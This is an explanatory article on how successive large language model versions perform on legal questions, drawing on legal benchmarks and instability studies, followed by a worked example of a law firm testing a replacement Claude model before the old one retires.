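The average mark for substance rose from 1.92 in 2024 to 4.3 in 2025. The two editions tested different models, so the rise shows progress in the field rather than from any one update. Clarity also improved, and Allens uses Google's Gemini 1.5 and 2.0 as its example. But the lawyers disliked the more conversational tone of several newer models, which persisted even though the prompt had established a legal context. Gemini 2.0 often began its answers with the words "Righto, let's break down".

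This is close to the pattern that users complain about, in which a newer version scores higher but writes in a less suitable style. The scores did not reflect the change in tone, because an answer could be clear and easy to read and still sound wrong for legal advice.

Newer models also tended to give too many citations. Gemini 2.0 and DeepSeek R1 often cited more sources than o1, but most of these were irrelevant or wrong and made otherwise accurate answers less clear. Across all models, the case or statute behind an answer was missing or invented 23 percent of the time. It is unclear how much Gemini's citations improved, because Allens gives two different averages for version 1.5, 0.64 and 1.19 marks out of three. Version 2.0 averaged 1.21.

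Progress between generations was uneven. GPT-4o and the later o1 performed about equally well overall, though GPT-4o's average was slightly higher and o1's marks varied less. Each averaged at least eight out of ten on six of the 30 questions. GPT-4o was much better on banking and real estate, and o1 did well on subjects that were difficult for most models, such as tax. The old Gemini 1.5 was one of the two best models on company law. A firm that specialized in one of these fields could therefore have got worse results by moving to a newer model.

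The international law firm Linklaters has a similar test of 50 questions on English law, marked the same way. In October 2023, Google's Bard scored highest, with 4.4 out of ten. In the second round, in early 2025, Gemini 2.0 scored 6.0 and o1 scored 6.4, according to Linklaters' report *UK*. The gains came from better substance and more accurate citations. Linklaters still advised against using either model for English legal advice without expert supervision.

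Neither firm appears to have published a 2026 edition, so their results don't show whether today's models still adopt the wrong tone or cite too much.

### Unstable legal answers

Irregular formatting or language is easier to correct than an answer that changes from one run to the next. In *LLMs Provide Unstable Answers to Legal Questions* (2025), Blair-Stanek and Van Durme gave GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 and Gemini 1.5 the facts and both sides' arguments for 500 disputes drawn from real cases, and asked which party should win. Even at temperature zero, all three models sometimes named different winners when given exactly the same question more than once.

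The share of questions that look unstable in such a test depends on the number of runs. If a model names the same party with probability p, the chance of at least one disagreement in k runs is

1 − pᵏ − (1 − p)ᵏ.

If a model names the same party 95 percent of the time, the chance that at least one run names a different party is 14 percent with three runs and 64 percent with twenty. An instability figure is therefore hard to interpret without the number of runs, and studies that used different numbers of runs can't be compared directly.

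Purushothama and colleagues (2025), in *Not Ready for the Bench*, asked models whether the ordinary meaning of a legal text covered a particular situation, a kind of question that some American judges have put to chatbots. Changing only the format of the question could produce a very different conclusion, and the models' answers agreed only weakly to moderately with people's judgments.

Khera and colleagues repeated one patent question, consisting of four true-or-false statements, at several temperatures. At 0.3, the answers were always the same. At 0.5, two small models, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B, gave several combinations of answers, and the most common combination appeared 88 percent of the time for Llama and 87 percent for Mistral. One question is not enough evidence for the paper's advice that 0.3 is the best setting.

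These findings concern the substance of answers, not their formatting or language, and none of them compares a model with its successor. They also come from older models, so the rates may be lower now. However, good lawyers often disagree about disputes that reach court, and a model's answer changes most easily when two options are nearly tied. In such cases, an answer that never changed would not necessarily be better, because it could leave the client unaware that the case was close.

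### Legal accuracy and clarity in 2026 models

No published study appears to have tested directly whether newer versions get better at law while their formatting or language becomes less regular. *LEXRUBRIC* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) provides the nearest evidence. It tested 18 models on 649 Chinese legal questions, some from real users and some in the style of the judicial examination. Legal experts wrote 12,337 criteria, and another model, Qwen3.6-27B, checked whether each answer met them.

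Each criterion belongs to one of six groups. One of these, clarity and structure, covers organization, suitable wording and a level of detail that fits the reader. The paper does not analyze updates, but its results include several pairs of earlier and later models. The figures are percentages of the available points:

| Update | Overall | Legal accuracy | Clarity and structure | Ethics and safety |
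|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.2 → V4-Pro | 60.0 → 62.2 | 54.2 → 54.2 | 89.0 → 87.5 | 61.2 → 27.6 |
| GLM-5 → GLM-5.1 | 63.3 → 70.0 | 56.9 → 62.1 | 90.5 → 92.9 | 22.0 → 26.8 |
| Kimi K2.5 → K2.6 | 73.4 → 75.2 | 66.6 → 68.5 | 92.4 → 92.7 | 40.9 → 42.6 |
| Qwen3-Max → Qwen3.6-Max-Preview | 74.4 → 75.1 | 68.5 → 69.5 | 92.9 → 94.6 | 69.6 → 59.8 |

All four later models scored higher overall, and three also scored higher on clarity. The fourth, DeepSeek, offers weak support for the complaint that more capable versions bring new irregularities, because its clarity score fell by 1.5 points. That drop corresponds to roughly nine of the 593 clarity criteria and could easily be chance. DeepSeek's score for following instructions, including any required format, rose from 75.4 to 78.2.

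The larger change in DeepSeek's answers was in ethics and safety, where the score fell by more than half. This group of criteria covers misleading or overconfident advice. One criterion, for a question about which creditor of a car owner gets paid first, requires the answer to say that the order should be checked against the registration records. An answer without that caution could still seem clear and well organized. Qwen's score in this group also fell, by about ten points, although its clarity improved.

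DeepSeek's newer version also did worse on the hardest examination questions, those on which every model scored below 75 percent. Its score on these fell from 51.2 to 40.4 percent, although its score on all the examination questions rose from 71.0 to 72.9 percent. The published averages imply that there were only about 14 of these hardest questions, so this result is fragile.

The grading is reasonably reliable for comparing models but less so for judging individual answers. The grader, Qwen3.6-27B, agreed with human experts on 79 percent of the criteria in a sample. It belongs to the same family as some of the models it graded, but three graders from other companies ranked the 18 models in almost the same order. Where the newer versions got much worse, the problem was a lack of caution rather than irregular formatting or language.

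## Replacing a model version in legal and other high-stakes work

Suppose a law firm uses Claude Opus 4.5 to read commercial contracts. For each contract, the model fills in a record with ten fields and writes a short summary. Lawyers check eight of the fields. They stopped checking the other two, the limit on liability and the deadline for canceling an automatic renewal, because the model almost never got them wrong.

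On November 23, 2026, Anthropic told customers that it would retire Opus 4.5 on January 22, 2027, and recommended Claude Opus 5.5 instead. These dates are real, but the firm and its test results are fictional.

### How long a version can stay fixed

The firm pinned its system to a dated version, so Anthropic could not move it to another model unannounced. But requests to a retired model fail, and Anthropic's *Model deprecations* promises only 60 days' notice, which is exactly what the firm got. Other customers have had between two and six months:

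| Version | Notice | Retirement | Recommended replacement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | September 30, 2026 | November 30, 2026 | Claude Sonnet 5.5 |
| Claude Opus 4.5 | November 23, 2026 | January 22, 2027 | Claude Opus 5.5 |
| GPT-4.1 | October 14, 2026 | January 14, 2027 | GPT-6 Luna |
| GPT-5.1 | October 1, 2026 | April 1, 2027 | GPT-6 Sol |

OpenAI gave GPT-4.1 customers three months' notice, half of what it normally promises. Some customers may be able to keep using a model after its shutdown date by buying dedicated capacity.

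Retirement dates also depend on who sells the model. In June 2026, Microsoft's published schedule for its cloud had GPT-4.1 retiring on October 14, three months before OpenAI's date. Amazon also sets its own dates for models on Bedrock, as does Google for the version of Claude it manages, so the firm might gain or lose time by using another platform.

Some platforms replace a retired model automatically. Microsoft normally retires a model 18 months after launch and grants no extensions. When two versions of GPT-4o reached their retirement date in March 2026, Microsoft moved standard customers to GPT-5.1. Customers can turn off automatic replacement, but then their system stops working on the retirement date. That would be the safer setting for the firm, because everyone notices an outage, while errors in clauses that nobody checks could go unnoticed for months. Google Cloud's auto-updated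 aliases are model names that switch to each new stable model, so they don't offer this protection.

Pinning also does not protect against faults in a developer's servers, like the one that put Thai characters into Claude's English answers in 2025. The firm can catch some of these faults by rerunning the same 30 contracts every morning. Each morning's test has a 96 percent chance of revealing a fault that damages 10 percent of answers (1 − 0.9³⁰), but a 26 percent chance of revealing one that damages 1 percent.

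The daily test needs a baseline, because results vary a little even when nothing is wrong. This variation can be very small in a large test. When Yu and colleagues had each Gemini Flash version grade the same search results three times, the standard deviation of its agreement with human graders was below 0.1 percentage points. Results from thirty contracts would vary more, so the firm should record results for several normal days before treating a change as a warning.

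### A test on the firm's own contracts

The firm first has to make sure its requests still work. Its software sets the temperature to zero, which Opus 4.5 accepts, but newer Claude models reject any temperature other than the default.

It then needs a regression test, a fixed set of cases that it runs on both versions to find what the new one breaks. *When Generic Prompt Improvements Hurt* (Commey, 2026) recommends at least 100 examples for an early-stage application, including unusual and deliberately difficult ones. It also recommends recording the exact prompt and model version.

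A hundred examples are too few to rule out rare, expensive errors. If the true error rate is p, the chance of seeing no errors in n independent values is (1 − p)ⁿ. With 100 values and an error rate of 3 percent, that chance is about 5 percent, so a perfect result is still compatible with a rate of nearly 3 percent. With 1,000 values, that rate falls to 0.3 percent. The firm therefore uses 500 contracts, which gives it 1,000 values for the two unchecked clauses.

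Lawyers have to read these contracts themselves to establish the right answers, because the firm's existing records contain the old version's undetected errors. If the new version corrected one of these errors, a test based on those records would count the correction as a mistake.

The firm sets a separate threshold for each requirement before it sees the results:

| Requirement | Threshold | Old version | New version | Met? |
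|---|---|---|---|---|
| Errors in the eight checked fields | No more than the old version | 400 of 4,000 | 240 of 4,000 | Yes |
| Errors in the two unchecked fields | At most 10 of 1,000 | 5 | 20 | No |
| Records that the software can read | At least 499 of 500 | 499 | 500 | Yes |
| Summaries that change a defined term | At most 5 of 500 | 3 | 4 | Yes |

A program can check whether a record is readable. Constrained decoding should prevent most format errors, but the firm still has to test for records that stop halfway. Another program can flag summaries in which a term such as "the Premises" has become "the building". To find verbal tics, the firm can list phrases that appear in many of the new summaries but few of the old ones, and have a lawyer decide whether they matter.

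Using a model to grade the summaries would save lawyers time, but the grader needs testing too. On the same 2019 collection, the update from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini sharply lowered agreement with human graders under one of Yu and colleagues' prompts but raised it from 39.0 to 45.1 percent under the other. The firm should therefore grade both sets of summaries with the same model version and prompt, and compare a sample of the grades with its lawyers' judgments.

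If the new version fails a threshold, the firm can try changing the prompt, but it then has to repeat the whole test. Commey tested small versions of Llama and Qwen with several changes to their prompts. Stricter rules about output format improved data extraction for both models. But when Commey added generic rules to the user's prompt, Qwen went from passing 26 of 30 cases on a test of citing sources to passing 9. The models were small and the test was short, but a drop of that size is unlikely to be due to chance.

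The firm should also keep its tests and prompts in its own files. OpenAI scheduled a November 30, 2026 shutdown of Evals, its product for running such tests, and of its service for storing reusable prompts.

### Why a higher average can fail the test

Across all ten fields, the old version got 91.9 percent of values right and the new one 94.8 percent. But in the two unchecked fields, the new version got 18 values wrong that the old one had right, and corrected only 3 of the old one's errors. If the update had made no difference to those fields, a split this uneven would occur less than once in 600 tests.

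Suppose lawyers find every error in the fields they check, and correcting each one costs $15 of their time. An error in an unchecked field reaches the client and costs $1,000 on average. Most of these errors do no harm, but a few lead to a missed deadline or a claim against the firm. Checking one more value costs $4.

| Cost for 500 contracts | Old version | New version | New version, with all ten fields checked |
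|---|---|---|---|
| Correcting errors that lawyers find | $6,000 | $3,600 | $3,900 |
| Errors that reach clients | $5,000 | $20,000 | $0 |
| Extra checking | $0 | $0 | $4,000 |
| Total | $11,000 | $23,600 | $7,900 |

The more accurate version would cost more than twice as much if the lawyers kept their current habits. It saves $2,400 on corrections but leaves 15 more errors undetected, so it would save money overall only if an undetected error cost less than $160 on average.

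Instead of rejecting the new version, lawyers could start checking the two clauses again, which would make it cheaper than the old one. Even if they missed one in ten of the errors in those clauses, the total cost would be $9,870. Checking every field would also lower the old version's cost slightly, to $10,075, but that is still more than the new version's.

It was reasonable for the firm's lawyers to check less, because they had seen the old version get these clauses right. But people may also check less because a text reads well. Mik (2024), in *Caveat Lector*, warned that fluent and superficially plausible answers discourage lawyers from verifying them. If a new version writes better summaries, lawyers could therefore check its work less at a time when they need to check it more.

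### A trial and a way back

Before relying on the new version, the firm can run both versions on every incoming contract and use only the old version's output. If it handles 200 contracts a week, the two unchecked fields will contain 400 values. In the regression test, one version was right and the other wrong on 21 of 1,000 such values, so a lawyer would have to look up about eight a week. This takes much less time than checking all 400, but it misses any error that both versions make in the same way.

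The firm can then use the new version for a tenth of its contracts. This trial can reveal problems that the test set did not cover, such as mistakes on an unusual type of contract or summaries that lawyers find tiring to read. It is too small to measure the error rate in the two clauses, because with 20 contracts a week and an error rate of 2 percent, the firm should expect less than one error a week.

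Each record should include the model version and the prompt that produced it. If a problem appears later, the firm can find every contract the new version handled and recheck the affected clause.

The firm can go back to Opus 4.5 only until January 22. If it switches in the last week of the notice period, it will have almost no time to find a problem and switch back. After January 22, the firm would need another option it has already tested. One candidate is Claude Opus 4.8, which Anthropic does not plan to retire before May 28, 2027. Opus 4.6 would be a poor choice because its earliest retirement date is February 5, only two weeks after Opus 4.5's. If no other model passes the test, lawyers may have to extract the two clauses themselves for a while.

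### Keeping the old version's correct answers

Researchers have tried to train new versions to keep their predecessors' correct answers. Echterhoff, Faghri and colleagues (2024), in *MUSCLE*, worked with adapters, which are small sets of extra weights that specialize a model for one task. When a developer updates the underlying model, customers who use an adapter normally train a new one. Echterhoff and colleagues then trained this new adapter further:

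1. The model predicts the next token in a training example.
2. If the prediction is right, training moves its probabilities toward those of the ordinary new version.
3. If the prediction is wrong, training moves them toward those of the old version.

On a multiple-choice test of everyday language, the update from Llama 1 to Llama 2 caused negative flips on 10.3 percent of all items. The additional training cut this to 6.1 percent. Accuracy rose from 72.9 to 79.5 percent, so some of the flips may have disappeared because the model became better. But negative flips fell by about 40 percent while total errors fell by only 24 percent, which suggests that imitating the old version also helped.

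The method worked less well when the new version was far better than the old one. For the update from Phi 1 to Phi 1.5, two small Microsoft models, it reduced flips on school mathematics by only 2 percent and lowered accuracy by 3 points. Phi 1 had solved just 3.4 percent of those problems, so the new version had little to gain from imitating it. Flips increased in one of the eight comparisons on multiple-choice tests.

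The firm can't use this method with Claude, because the method requires access to both models' internal probabilities and the ability to train the new one. Both versions must also divide text into the same tokens. Customers who run downloadable models on their own computers can meet these conditions if the tokens match, but they have less need to update because nobody else can retire their model.

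A different approach is to keep both versions running and send risky requests to the old one. Sheng and Lu tried this with the riskiest 10 percent of items, as ranked by signals such as how much the two versions' probabilities differed. They report three cases. The counts below follow from their percentages:

| Update and test | Lost answers recovered | Gains given up | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
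| Qwen2 → 2.5, school mathematics | 12 of 45 | About 16 | −0.3 points |
| Llama 3 → 3.1, short programs | 8 of 26 | About 8 | 0.0 points |
| Gemma 1.1 → 2, short programs | 5 of 17 | About 2 | +1.8 points |

Only the Gemma case was a clear net gain, of three programming problems out of 164. Sheng and Lu also chose the signals after seeing the results, so a customer who had to choose in advance might do worse. For the Qwen update, simply using the new model's confidence would have caught 18 of the 45 lost answers instead of 12.

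Routing questions this way can easily lose more correct answers than it recovers, because a better new version has usually gained more than it has lost. In the earlier example of 1,000 contract questions, 48 answers went from right to wrong with the new version, and 98 went from wrong to right. Sending a random tenth of the questions to the old version would recover about five correct answers and lose about ten. To break even, a routing signal has to select lost answers at about twice the rate it selects gained ones. This is difficult for a signal based on disagreement, because the two versions disagree in both cases.

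The firm could instead use the old version, Opus 4.5, for the two unchecked clauses, where its test showed that version is better. This would recover 18 correct values and lose 3, but it would work only until January 22, and the firm would pay for two models. Sending those clauses to a lawyer has no such deadline and keeps the new version's gains.

### Professional and legal duties

American lawyers remain responsible for their work whatever tools they use. In Formal Opinion 512 (2024), the American Bar Association explained how existing duties such as competence, confidentiality and supervision apply to generative AI. How much a lawyer must check depends on the tool and the task. In the opinion's example, a lawyer who uses a tool to summarize many long contracts need not read them all if the lawyer has tested the tool on a smaller set and found the summaries accurate.

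This example fits the firm well, but the model it tested was Opus 4.5. The opinion also states that a specialized legal tool "may require less independent verification or review", particularly if a lawyer's earlier experience gives a reasonable basis for relying on it. A new version weakens that basis because the lawyers have no experience with it. On a cautious reading, they should return to fuller checking until they have tested the replacement.

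Not everyone accepts this allowance, even for an unchanged tool. An article in the National Law Review criticizes the Mississippi bar for repeating the passage word for word and argues that trust should not be the starting point for a technology whose main professional risk is "plausible falsehood".

The Alabama State Bar, in Formal Opinion 2026-01, *Artificial Intelligence Use*, agrees with the American Bar Association that AI creates no new ethical duties but that lawyers stay fully responsible for the result. The opinion also covers AI agents, according to National Law Review's *Alabama State Bar Issues AI Ethics Guidance for Lawyers* (2026). Since senior lawyers have a duty to supervise, it would be sensible for one of them to approve a version change and keep a record of the test.

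Article 15 of the EU AI Act requires high-risk systems to reach an appropriate level of accuracy, robustness and cybersecurity and to "perform consistently in those respects throughout their lifecycle". Providers must also state the system's accuracy in its instructions for use. The article sets no maximum negative flip rate, but a provider whose new version got worse at an important part of the task could struggle to argue that the system had performed consistently, even if its average performance had improved.

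Few law firms are likely to fall under this rule. In the administration of justice, the high-risk category covers AI that courts, or people acting for them, use to research and interpret facts and law or to apply the law to a case. A tool that helps a judge analyze the evidence is probably included. The category also covers similar uses in alternative dispute resolution, such as arbitration. It does not cover a firm's use of AI to extract clauses for its own clients.

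These duties are also not yet in force. According to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (July 2026), the EU postponed the requirements for high-risk systems. They will apply from December 2, 2027 to listed uses such as those in the courts, and from August 2, 2028 to AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

American rules for medical devices deal with planned changes more directly. A manufacturer normally needs a new review by the Food and Drug Administration before it makes a change that could significantly affect a device's safety or effectiveness. Since 2022, the law has allowed it to submit a "predetermined change control plan". The plan describes the intended changes, explains how the manufacturer will test and introduce them, and assesses their benefits and risks. If the agency approves the plan, the manufacturer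 can make those changes without another submission.

A plan has to be specific, so a promise to adopt whatever model a developer releases next would probably not qualify. The law firm doesn't need a regulator's approval for its update, but it can follow the same principle by setting its tests and thresholds before it knows how the new version performs. Otherwise, as the old version's retirement date approaches, the firm would be tempted to decide that 20 errors in 1,000 are acceptable after all.

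### Whether to wait

A firm that stays on an old version avoids new irregularities and is familiar with the old version's errors. Its lawyers may know, for example, that Opus 4.5 often misreads payment terms in amended contracts, and check those terms first. Echterhoff and colleagues count it as an inconsistency when an update replaces one wrong answer with another, because users may have learned to deal with the old mistake and the change makes that knowledge useless.

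Waiting also lets the firm go straight from Opus 4.5 to 5.5 and skip Opus 4.6, 4.7, 4.8 and 5, each of which would have needed its own test and might have broken something different.

But the old version's errors continue for as long as the firm keeps it, which in the example means 160 more errors in the checked fields for every 500 contracts. With all ten fields checked, the new version would cost $3,100 less per 500 contracts than the old one does now, so at 200 contracts a week, each month of delay costs the firm about $5,000. If the lawyers were unwilling to do the extra checking, the firm would do better to wait until the retirement date.

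The firm also lost time by waiting for the retirement notice before it began testing. Opus 5.5 had been available since September, and starting then would have given the firm about four months with both versions available, twice the notice period. Testing each suitable version when it comes out does not commit the firm to switching. The firm could have kept Opus 4.5 through the autumn and still known, before the notice arrived, which two clauses its lawyers would need to start checking again.
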